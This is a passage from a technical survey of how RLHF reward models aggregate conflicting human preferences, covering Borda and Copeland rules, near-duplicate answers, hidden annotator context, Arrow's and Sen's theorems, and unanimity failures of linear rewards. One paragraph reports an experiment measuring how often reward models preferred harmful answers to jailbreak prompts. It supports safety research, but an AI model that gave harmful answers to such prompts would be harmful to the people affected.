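$$\sum_{z \neq y} \bar{P}(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the Borda score of $y$ divided by the number of annotators. For red it is $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$, or 7 points divided by five annotators. The right-hand side is the model's prediction of the same quantity, which is why the averages matched.

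It remains to show that a higher Borda score always goes with a higher fitted score. Add $\tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself. Since $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the right-hand side becomes $f(r(y))$, where

$$f(t) = \sum_{z} \sigma\big(t - r(z)\big)$$

and the sum now runs over all the answers, including $y$. This is the same function for every answer. The logistic function is increasing, so $f$ is increasing too, and one answer has a higher $f(r(y))$ than another exactly when it has a higher $r(y)$. The fitted scores and the Borda scores therefore rank the answers in the same order.

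The proof assumes that a finite best fit exists, which is false if, for example, there are only two answers and everyone prefers the same one. In the example with red, green and blue, everyone prefers red to green, but green's score cannot fall without limit because two people prefer green to blue and three prefer blue to red. A common fix is to add a small penalty on large scores, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ with $\lambda > 0$, which guarantees exactly one best fit. The penalty adds $\lambda r(y)$ to the right-hand side of the equation for each answer. That term also increases with $r(y)$, so the ranking is still Borda's.

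Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets actual wins equal to predicted wins to Ernst Zermelo, who studied tournament scoring in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model correctly described the contests. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the link to Borda in close to its present form, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF.

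The proof doesn't require the annotators' choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model. The colour choices don't follow it, and the fit still produces the Borda ranking. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, is therefore too pessimistic when it warns that the link to any clean voting rule disappears if the model is wrong. But the chapter correctly points out that if developers show some kinds of answer more often than others, or if different groups of annotators judge different pairs, the resulting rule is no longer a Borda count of the whole population over all the answers.

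Real reward models also cannot score each answer separately, because they use the same parameters to score every answer. This can cause worse failures, such as scoring one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

Training the policy preserves the Borda order, in that the answers with the highest Borda scores gain the most probability relative to the starting model. The gains need not be proportional to the scores, although *Aggregation* suggests they are for direct preference optimization. If the starting model gives each colour equally often and the penalty strength is $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy answers red about 95% of the time, even though red has 7 points to blue's 6 and three people in five prefer blue.

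### Near-copies

The winner changes if we add three more answers, scarlet, crimson and ruby, that everyone ranks equal to red. If a tie counts as half a point, each of the four reds earns 5 points against green, 2 against blue and 7.5 against the other reds, or 14.5 in total. Blue earns 3 points against each red and 3 against green, which makes 15. Green still has 2. Blue now wins, although nobody has changed how they rank red, blue and green. The fitted scores also put blue first, at about 2.50, with each red at about 2.43 and green at 0.

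The winner changes because Borda scores depend on the opponents. Against green, red wins 100% of the votes and blue only 60%, so red does better by 40 points. Against a red opponent, red ties at 50% while blue wins 60%, and against a blue opponent, red wins 40% while blue ties at 50%. In both cases red does worse by 10 points. Red therefore beats blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the pool of opponents. Green, which nobody ranks first, was a third of the original pool and is a sixth of the enlarged one, so red wins in the original pool and blue wins in the enlarged one.

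Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. They are a limited problem in elections, where few candidates are nearly identical, but a language model can produce any number of them. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model tends to concentrate its probability on a few kinds of answer, so a sample of its answers repeats the same content many times with different wording, order or length. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect. The number of versions of an answer in the data depends largely on sampling and filtering, so it is weak evidence of what people prefer.

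The effect on users is less direct. Blue leads the reds by only 0.08 points, and there are four reds, so unless the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak, the trained policy may still answer with some shade of red more often than with blue.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a remedy. They ask that when a developer adds a near-copy of an answer, the two should receive almost the same score and no other score should change much. They prove that the standard fit fails this test and propose giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. Imagine all possible answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. The weight $w(y)$ of an answer in the data is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The new loss is

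$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,\bar{P}(y \succ z)\, \log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with answers at three corners of a square. The answer at the top right has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added just to its left, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two answers fall only slightly. If the four reds likewise shared a third of the total weight, and blue and green had a third each, red would win again.

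In a small test, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and to play three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, answers about romance had the highest average score at first, but answers about art did after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed. The problem can therefore occur outside a toy example, but the researchers set up the copies and the annotators themselves and draw no conclusion about how common it is in practice.

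The remedy also requires someone to choose a measure of similarity. The guarantee assumes that each annotator finds answers that are close together about equally good. Two replies that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of the same drug may differ by one character, and a measure based on wording could treat them as near-copies. Even a sensible measure can decide the winner. In the colour example, with all four reds in the pool, red wins if the measure assigns green 25% of the space, and blue wins if it assigns green 15%. Halpern and colleagues comment that the method moves the burden from detecting duplicates to deciding when answers count as close.

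### Hidden context

So far we could see what each of the five people chose, but a reward model has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they followed and what mood they were in. They prove that the standard fit uses the Borda rule to combine choices across all these unrecorded differences.

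They illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who needed to know. The reward model has no record that there were two groups.

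Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Suppose that unrecorded differences add a random amount to each person's utility for each answer, drawn independently from the same distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild further conditions, the standard fit then ranks answers by their average utility. This result supports treating disagreement as noise, but only when the noise has the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant divides people far more than most topics do, so it does not meet this condition.

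One experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues uses artificial data in which some answers are more divisive than others. Each answer is a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.8, it is also the answer's utility. Above 0.8, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so on average it still equals the number. A ranking by average utility would put 1 at the top. But half the time every answer above 0.8 has zero utility and loses to nearly all the others, so the Borda rule ranks 1 level with 0.45. The scores they fitted to such data closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility.

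Their other experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from 2022. They trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both together, without labels showing which standard applied to which pair. They tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, the model trained on harmlessness did so on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%.

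The researchers also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The ranges accounted for a larger part of the variation in the combined data than in either half, which suggests that the method can detect a variable nobody recorded. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range, so that an answer had to look acceptable under both standards, one version preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. Without this cautious ranking, the same version preferred the harmful answer on 32.1% of the jailbreaks, which was worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the ranking.

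The models and prompts date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of jailbreaks. They are also weaker evidence for the Borda rule than the artificial data, because a model trained on a mixture of two standards would probably fall between them under many other rules too. The experiment does show that failing to record which question the annotator was answering in each comparison can affect safety.

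### Taking a majority vote first

Keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair, as is common, changes the voting rule. Every share $\bar{P}(y \succ z)$ becomes 0 or 1, so the sum of an answer's shares is the number of majority votes it wins against other answers. Ranking answers by this count is Copeland's rule, which dates from 1951. The same proof applies, with the penalty on large scores to keep the fit finite. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first.

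A majority winner wins all its contests, so Copeland's rule always puts it first, however many copies of its rivals there are. Without a majority winner, copies can change the result. Suppose one majority prefers red to green, another prefers green to blue, and a third prefers blue to red. Each colour wins one contest. Adding a near-copy of red gives blue a second win and puts it first.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves the link to Copeland's rule and uses it to explain why RLHF works well in practice despite the Borda result. The paper argues that in most datasets, each pair of answers has at most one label. The shares are then already 0 or 1, and the standard fit gives the highest score to the majority winner if there is one.

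This explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because when a pair has only one label, the majority is a single person. Suppose the developer asks one random person about each pair of colours, chosen afresh for each pair. Red wins both its contests 40% of the time, blue wins both of its contests 36% of the time, and each colour wins one contest in the remaining 24% of cases. Red therefore comes first more often than blue, although most people prefer blue to red. On average red wins 1.4 contests, blue 1.2 and green 0.4, which are their Borda scores per person. The guarantee that Xiao and colleagues prove therefore applies to the majority among the recorded labels, which can differ from the majority among people. A reward model trained on many similar prompts would probably average over such labels and so move back towards the Borda ranking.

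This may be why researchers describe the same method differently. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training a reward model to finding Copeland winners, while Siththaranjan and colleagues describe it as a Borda count. Both can be right, depending on whether the data contain only the majority's choice in each comparison or the full split of votes.

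### Broad acceptability and blandness

Copeland's rule treats a three-to-two victory the same as a five-to-zero one. The best argument for the Borda rule is that it uses more of the information in people's rankings. Blue's three supporters rank it one step above red, and red's two supporters rank it two steps above blue, with green in between. The Borda rule adds up these steps, which gives four for red and three for blue, so red wins by one point. Red is also nobody's last choice, while two of the five people rank blue last.

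Critics object that green should be irrelevant to a choice between red and blue. A defender can reply that green's position in a voter's ranking is informative, since a person who ranks several answers between two others may well care more about the difference between those two. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, discusses a weaker requirement that lets the result between two options depend on how many others each voter ranks between them. The Borda rule meets this requirement.

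The strength of this evidence depends on the pool of answers. If a diner ranks fifteen of a restaurant's twenty dishes between the fish and the stew, the diner probably likes one much more than the other. But if those fifteen are versions of the same soup, their number is very weak evidence of a strong preference. Generated text contains near-copies of this kind, which weakens the main argument for using the Borda rule in RLHF, even if one accepts that argument for elections.

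Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours consensus, in that it tends to choose an answer no group strongly objects to and to rank divisive answers lower. They also mention the classic complaint that this rewards blandness. Suppose half the annotators love dry humour and dislike absurd humour, and the other half the reverse. A chatbot offers a dry joke, an absurd joke, a mild joke that everyone ranks second and a feeble one that everyone ranks third. The mild joke wins with an average of 2 points per person, against 1.5 each for the dry and absurd jokes and 1 for the feeble joke, although it is nobody's favourite.

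If everyone has to hear the same joke, the mild one is a defensible choice, since either of the others would leave half the audience with the joke they like least. But a chatbot can tell different people different jokes, and if it uses a single winner, nobody gets their favourite. The complaint about blandness is therefore partly about using one score for all users. It is also partly about which answers are in the pool. Without the feeble joke, the other three tie at 1 point each, so the mild joke wins only because the pool includes an answer that nobody much likes.

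The Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If blue's three supporters always chose green over red, blue would win with 6 points to green's 5 and red's 4. Paid annotators who never learn how the developer uses their choices have little reason to try this, but users who want to change a chatbot's behaviour might.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a theoretical paper from 2026, gives some reason to think that diverse preferences alone do not usually make RLHF fail. It compares the trained model's average usefulness with the best achievable average. The trained model comes close to the best if the answers in the comparison data come from the same distribution as the model's own answers before RLHF, and the loss is moderate unless the distributions differ greatly. They would differ if a developer reused comparisons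 of another model's answers. In the colour example, such a change could reduce green's share of the pool from a third to a sixth, which would change the winner from red to blue even if everyone's opinions stayed the same.

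## Fairness tests for aggregation and what the impossibility theorems show

Under the Borda rule, the order of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the pool, and Copeland's rule treats a narrow majority like a unanimous one. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks reasonable on its own. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved a similar result about individual liberty. Some researchers conclude from these results that RLHF can never align a model with everybody. Others use the conditions as tests to find where the usual way of fitting a reward model goes wrong.

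### Arrow's theorem

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, gives an example of a group that ranks three answers:

| Share of the group | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 45% | B, C, A |
| 25% | C, A, B |

B has the most first choices. But if C is eliminated for having the fewest, its supporters' votes pass to A, which then beats B by 55% to 45%. (The paper's text attributes these two results to the wrong rules.) Majority votes on each pair don't produce an overall winner either, because A beats B with 55%, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 70%. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

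Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings into a group ranking, and asked whether any of them meets five conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The group ranking is consistent: if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B. This is unanimity, also called Pareto optimality.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
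- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair fails only consistency, as the cycle shows. The Borda rule fails only independence, which is why blue's supporters in the colour example could make blue win by ranking green above red.

The cycle also helps explain why the conditions conflict. Suppose the 30% and the 45% always get their way when they agree. Both prefer B to C, so the group ranking must put B above C. If it also puts A above C, the 30% have overruled everyone else, who all prefer C to A. If it does not, B must be above A for the ranking to be consistent, and the 45% have overruled everyone else, who all prefer A to B. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed alone on one pair, and unanimity, independence and consistency extend its power to every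 other pair. The proof starts with the whole population, which gets its way by unanimity, and keeps dividing the powerful group until one person is left.

### Sen's theorem on liberty

Sen's theorem concerns rules that choose an option and need not rank the rest. It drops consistency and independence and adds a weak liberty requirement: at least two people must each be able to decide one matter that is private to them. Sen proved that no rule can both meet this requirement and respect unanimity for every combination of preferences.

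In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would least like nobody to read it. Prude has the right to decide between reading it and nobody reading it, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd has the same right over whether Lewd or nobody reads it, which rules out nobody reading it. Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so unanimity rules out Lewd reading it, and no option is left.

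Mishra adapts the example to two annotators and three outputs, one calling a political party fascist, one denying that it is fascist, and one describing its agenda as complicated. As printed, the example contains no conflict, because both annotators rank "complicated" above "fascist" and the rule can choose the denial. There would be a conflict if the second annotator ranked "fascist" first, the denial second, and "complicated" last.

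### From the theorems to the impossibility of universal alignment

Mishra's argument has five steps:

1. RLHF with several annotators turns their rankings of outputs into one ranking, so it contains a voting rule.
2. A democratic version would treat all annotators alike and meet Arrow's conditions.
3. By Arrow's theorem, no voting rule does.
4. A universally aligned model would also respect every user's private preferences, such as a student's wish not to encounter language that the student considers racist.
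5. By Sen's theorem, no rule can guarantee this for more than one person and also respect unanimity.

Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule exists for democratic RLHF and that universal alignment by RLHF is impossible. Mishra therefore recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for specific groups of users.

Step 2 sets a stricter standard than democracy requires. The Borda rule gives every annotator the same weight and fails only the independence condition, and few people would call an election undemocratic for that reason. Arrow's theorem does show that every developer has to give up some condition. Two companies could start with identical judgements, give up different conditions and train models that behave differently, which is a good reason for developers to publish their aggregation rules.

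Step 5 supports a weaker conclusion than Mishra's claim that any model trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". Sen proved that liberty and unanimity conflict for some combinations of preferences, not all. The conflict also depends on people caring about each other's private affairs. If each student cares only about what their own tutoring program says, a developer can satisfy them all by giving them different answers. If the developer instead gives every student the same answer, no choice between answers is private to anyone, so Sen's liberty requirement doesn't apply. A student's complaint about the shared answer would then stand even if Sen's theorem were false.

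### Strength of preference, limited disagreement and chance

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If a developer knew how much each person valued each answer, on a scale that was the same for everyone, adding up these values would give a consistent group ranking that respects unanimity and has no dictator. The order of A and B would depend only on how much people value A and B. This avoids the impossibility only if the scale is common to everyone, so measuring each person's strength of preference on a separate scale is not enough. Sen's result stands even with a common scale, because in the book example the order of preferences rules out all three options, however strong those preferences are.

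The impossibility also weakens if people disagree in limited ways. *Aggregation*, the Stanford textbook chapter, discusses single-peaked preferences. Suppose answers differ only in length, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite length. Majority votes among an odd number of people then never form a cycle, and the median favourite length beats every other length. The 30–45–25 group cannot have single-peaked preferences, because each of the three answers is somebody's last choice, and under single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle answer last.

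Real answers differ in tone, caution, accuracy and length all at once, so cycles can return. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But a cycle among poor answers need not affect which answer comes first. Sen's conflict can also disappear if people have no preferences about what others read in private.

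A language model can also vary its answers at random. For example, a developer could pick one annotator at random for each prompt and follow that person's ranking. Each ranking would be consistent and respect unanimity, the chance that A finishes above B would depend only on how people rank those two, and everyone would have an equal chance of deciding. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer a maximal lottery, which sets the probabilities so that no fixed answer is expected to beat the lottery in a majority vote. In the 30–45–25 group, it gives A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10%. Random answers are attractive for jokes, but less so for deciding whether a model should explain how to make a poison. Randomizing does not help with Sen's theorem, since every option in the book example breaks a condition and a lottery has to pick one.

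Mishra's argument from Arrow therefore holds for rules that use only rankings, must handle every combination of them, and return one definite result. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable. They argue that the conditions worth having depend on the decision, and that training a reward model differs from holding an election.

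### Scores for answers nobody has judged

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that each voter ranks them all. In RLHF the options are all possible pairs of a prompt and an answer. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Each annotator sees very few of the possible answers, and very few annotators see any given answer.

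An election produces a winner or a short list of winners, but a reward model has to score answers that did not exist when people voted. Dai and Fleisig liken this to rating any new candidate who might stand, as well as the current ones. They divide the task into generalising from judgements to new answers and deciding how to combine conflicting judgements, and observe that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on the first.

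They therefore restate the voting tests to cover answers and people outside the training data. Under their version of unanimity, if everyone in the population prefers one answer to another by more than some margin, the reward model must score the preferred answer higher by more than that margin. Some other tests matter less, such as a rule against ties, which is important for choosing a president but not for scoring answers.

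Their restatement of the majority-winner test is less successful. It replaces the majority with the population's average strength of preference, which makes it a test of average utility and can give a different result. If two people prefer an answer by one point each and a third opposes it by three, most people favour the answer but the average preference is negative.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

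Unanimity is the least demanding of these tests. The Borda rule passes it because an answer that everyone ranks above another gets more points from every voter. The standard fit also passes when each answer can have any score, but a real reward model can fail because it uses the same parameters to score every answer.

A reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called features, and computes the score from them. In the simplest case the score is linear, meaning that the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

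$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot x_y = \theta_1 x_{y,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{y,d}$$

Here $x_y$ is the list of features of answer $y$, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $d$ is the number of features. Such a model cannot produce every ranking. If length is the only feature, the model can rank the longest or the shortest answer first, but never one of medium length.

Suppose there are two features, warmth and detail. Two of three people like both equally, and the third dislikes warmth and does not care about detail. The developer collects everyone's votes on two prompts, each with two answers:

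| Pair | First answer's extra warmth | First answer's extra detail | People who prefer the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth pair | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| Mixed pair | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

In both pairs, the Bradley–Terry model should predict a two-thirds share, which requires a lead of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 points. The best fit gives warmth a weight of 0.69 and detail a weight of zero. The two people who like detail were already voting for the warmer answer, so adding detail to it could not win more votes.

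On a new prompt, one answer is less warm than the other by 1 and more detailed by 2. All three people prefer it. Two of them value the added detail more than the lost warmth, and the third prefers less warmth. But the model scores it 0.69 points below the other answer.

Adding the unanimous vote to the data does not always help. Suppose the two answers to the new prompt are nearly identical, and the one everyone prefers is 0.01 lower in warmth and 0.02 higher in detail. The best fit to all three pairs gives warmth a weight of 0.63 and detail a weight of 0.11, so the preferred answer still scores 0.004 points lower. If the developer could score each answer separately, they could raise the preferred answer's score without affecting the other pairs. With shared weights, every adjustment also changes the predictions for the warmth pair and the mixed pair, and the extra loss there outweighs the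 small gain.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this problem affects a whole family of methods. They consider any rule that chooses the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{y \neq z} n_{y \succ z}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(z) - r_\theta(y)\big)$$

where $n_{y \succ z}$ is the number of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for scoring $z$ above $y$ by a given amount. The Bradley–Terry loss is the case $\ell(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$. Their theorem requires some score gap to have a lower penalty than a tie. The penalty must also either be convex and never decrease, or be strictly convex. (A convex penalty grows at least as fast for large errors as for small ones.) For every such rule, they prove, there are votes for which the fitted reward reverses a unanimous preference.

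The theorem assumes that the features are fixed, that each person's ranking could come from a linear reward, and that everyone ranks every answer in the data. Collecting more votes on the same answers would therefore not prevent the failure. The proof uses three disputed answers and three near-copies, and everyone ranks one near-copy slightly above its original. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that the printed proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but that the result holds once it is corrected. The theorem shows that votes causing the failure exist, but not that they are common.

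The reward model also fails pairwise majority consistency on the same votes. When the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that the reward model can produce, this test requires the model to produce it. The Borda rule fails this test even without shared weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the reversal by comparing the weights to a limited budget. If people agreed on everything, the fitted weights could grow without limit. When people disagree, a large score gap incurs a heavy penalty from those who prefer the lower-scored answer, which keeps the weights small. Pairs that differ a lot, or kinds of comparison that occur often, then have the most influence on how the budget is allocated. In the warmth and detail example, suppose the unanimous pair differed by 1 and 2 instead of 0.01 and 0.02. The best fit would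 then put the answer that everyone prefers about 2.8 points ahead. As a result, the less warm answer in the warmth pair would score slightly higher, even though two out of three people prefer the warmer one.

### A rule that keeps unanimous preferences

Ge and colleagues prove that taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting ensures pairwise majority consistency, but that no linear rule using only the majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity. The majority verdicts may form a ranking that no linear reward can produce. The rule must then reverse at least one verdict, and because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% one, it may reverse a unanimous verdict.

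They propose a rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that uses both majority wins and unanimous preferences to build the ranking from the top down. First place goes to the answer with the most majority wins, as under Copeland's rule, provided that some set of weights can put it first and still correctly order every pair on which everyone agrees. If no weights can do this, the developer tries the answer with the next most wins. Each later place is filled in the same way, with the places above it fixed. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, checks whether suitable weights exist, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of answers.

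The rule passes unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an answer first if more than half the people do, and keeps the top answer first if someone moves it up their ranking. The guarantee assumes that each person's ranking could come from a linear reward, so at least one set of weights respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues show that, instead of complete rankings, the rule needs only the direction of each majority and a list of unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate from samples. But unanimity is hard to establish from a sample, and a large enough group may have no unanimous pairs. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical result and do not claim that it trains better models.

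### When the usual methods pass

With one label per pair and no constraints on the scores, the standard fit passes the majority tests. Xiao and colleagues use this result to explain RLHF's success, but they also prove that the fit can fail unanimity. In their counterexample, a single annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The fit gives all three the same score, although the only vote on A and B favoured A. This failure is not very troubling, since the vote is unanimous only because one person voted, and no ranking could match all three choices.

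A reward model can also pass every test based on the recorded votes merely because each prompt has its own dictator. If a single annotator ranks all the answers to a prompt, the choices contain no cycle and an unrestricted fit reproduces that person's ranking.

Xiao and colleagues prove that, when pairs have several labels, a reward model fitted only to the majority verdict on each pair passes unanimity as well as the majority tests, provided that everyone ranks all the answers and the model can assign any scores. It passes unanimity because if everyone prefers answer A to answer B, A beats B and every answer that B beats. Ge and colleagues show that the same idea fails when scores must be linear, a case that Xiao and colleagues' assumptions exclude.

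Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail even with larger reward models, which come closer to scoring each answer freely. It can fail when the score is a polynomial in the features of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Their proof for polynomials uses more answers as the degree increases, with 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. In each case there are more answers than adjustable coefficients. A large enough model therefore preserves unanimity on a given dataset, but unanimity can fail again on a larger dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the networks behind language models.

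Their positive result is that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about answers nobody has compared, if the comparisons in the data cover all directions equally and have the same length. A comparison's direction depends on how much the two answers differ on each feature relative to the others, and its length is the overall size of the difference. The proof assumes that each person's preferences are linear, that at least two people's preferences point in different directions, and that the loss is convex, smooth and never decreasing, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

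This is because, with such balanced data and weights of a fixed overall size, the loss from each person's votes depends only on the angle between the model's weights and that person's. If the model rejects a change that everyone would welcome, turning its weights towards that change can reduce all these angles at once. That lowers the loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each comparison. Covering all directions is much harder when a model has hundreds or thousands of features, and would probably require reweighting the data or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that equal coverage alone is not enough if lengths vary, and that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly balanced data. They doubt this last failure matters, because if 51% of people hold one view and 49% another, pairwise majority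 consistency requires the model to follow the 51% completely, and a compromise may be preferable.

### The smallest correction

Nasipuri and colleagues leave the data as they are and calculate how far a linear reward would have to bend. They allow each answer a correction, so that its score becomes

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot x_y + \varepsilon_y$$

and look for the weights and corrections that pass the tests with the smallest total correction, $\sum_y |\varepsilon_y|$. Where majority verdicts form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it but keep every unanimous pair. A solution always exists, whatever people's preferences are and however the developer chose the comparisons.

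They prove that the total correction for $m$ answers never has to exceed $\eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$, where $\eta$ is the gap required between an answer and one that should rank below it. This guarantee is modest, because a developer could get exactly that total by setting all the weights to zero, writing down an acceptable ranking and spacing the scores $\eta$ apart. Since the bound is proportional to $\eta$, a small total may also reflect a small $\eta$ rather than a good model.

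Each correction applies only to one answer in the data, so the corrections can't be used for new answers. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalises the weights for each comparison they get wrong without the corrections. They tested the weights alone on data from an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements about a question. Each trial used 500 questions and 768 features. Weights from the standard Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences, compared with 0.4% and 1.7% for the second method.

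The 2.2% suggests that reversed unanimity can occur in real data, at least with a simple reward on features from a general-purpose text model. The improvement is harder to interpret because the weights were tested on the same rankings that produced them, so the figures do not show how well the weights would score new statements. The comparison also favours the new method, which directly targets majority verdicts, while the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to match the size of each vote.

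### Representing people and keeping one consistent reward

All these repairs take the features as given, but developers also choose how much detail the features capture. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides the misfit of a reward model into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^{*} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{p} \,\|\, \tilde{p}_\phi)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{p}_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

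The left side is the amount by which the reward's loss exceeds that of perfect predictions. On the right, $\bar{p}$ is the share of choices that favour one answer over another, $\tilde{p}_\phi$ is that share averaged over all pairs that look the same to the feature map $\phi$, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the share that the reward predicts. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two shares are. The first term is the loss added by features too coarse to tell some answers apart. The second is the loss added by fitting a single set of scores to the averaged shares, and cycles make it larger.

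Three answers can form a cycle in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two to one. If the features cannot distinguish the first answer from the third, the averaged shares are all 50%, and equal scores fit them perfectly even though the underlying preferences still form a cycle. If the features distinguish all three answers, the cycle appears in the shares and no scores can fit it.

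The paper proves that, as features become more detailed, the lower bound on the misfit from coarse features falls while the lower bound on the misfit from inconsistency rises. The proof assumes that each annotator has stable utilities with random disturbances, that more detailed features keep every distinction the coarser ones made, and that score gaps stay within certain limits. In experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total misfit was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

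A reward model that is free to ignore extra detail can always reproduce its earlier scores, so these bounds do not show that more detail makes the best possible fit worse. In the three-answer example, the best reward gives every answer the same score with either set of features, and the total misfit is identical. The poorer results with very detailed features must therefore have another cause, such as limited data or restrictions on how the model computes its scores. The example does show that a reward model can appear consistent because its features hide a disagreement, and that a single score still cannot resolve the disagreement once it is revealed.

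## Strength of preference and comparisons between people

A single score cannot resolve every disagreement, and one based on counting votes may not even serve people well on average. Suppose five people compare answers A and B. Three are better off with A by 0.1 each, and the other two are worse off with A by 0.9 each. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins by three votes to two. But choosing A over B lowers total welfare by 1.5, because the first three people gain 0.3 in total and the other two lose 1.8.

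### Why pooled choices do not reveal welfare

The votes would be the same if the three gained 0.9 each and the two lost 0.1 each, and A would then raise total welfare by 2.5. A developer who has only the votes cannot tell these groups apart, so no way of counting the votes picks the better answer for both groups.

The Bradley–Terry model seems to avoid this problem, because it assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person picks A with probability $\sigma(\eta g)$, where $g$ is their gain from A and $\eta$ sets how sharply choices respond to differences in welfare. With $\eta = 10$, the three who gain from A pick it 73% of the time, and the two who lose almost never do. A then gets 44% of the votes and loses, as it should. A wins only if $\eta$ is above about 16, where someone who gains 0.1 picks A more than five times in six.

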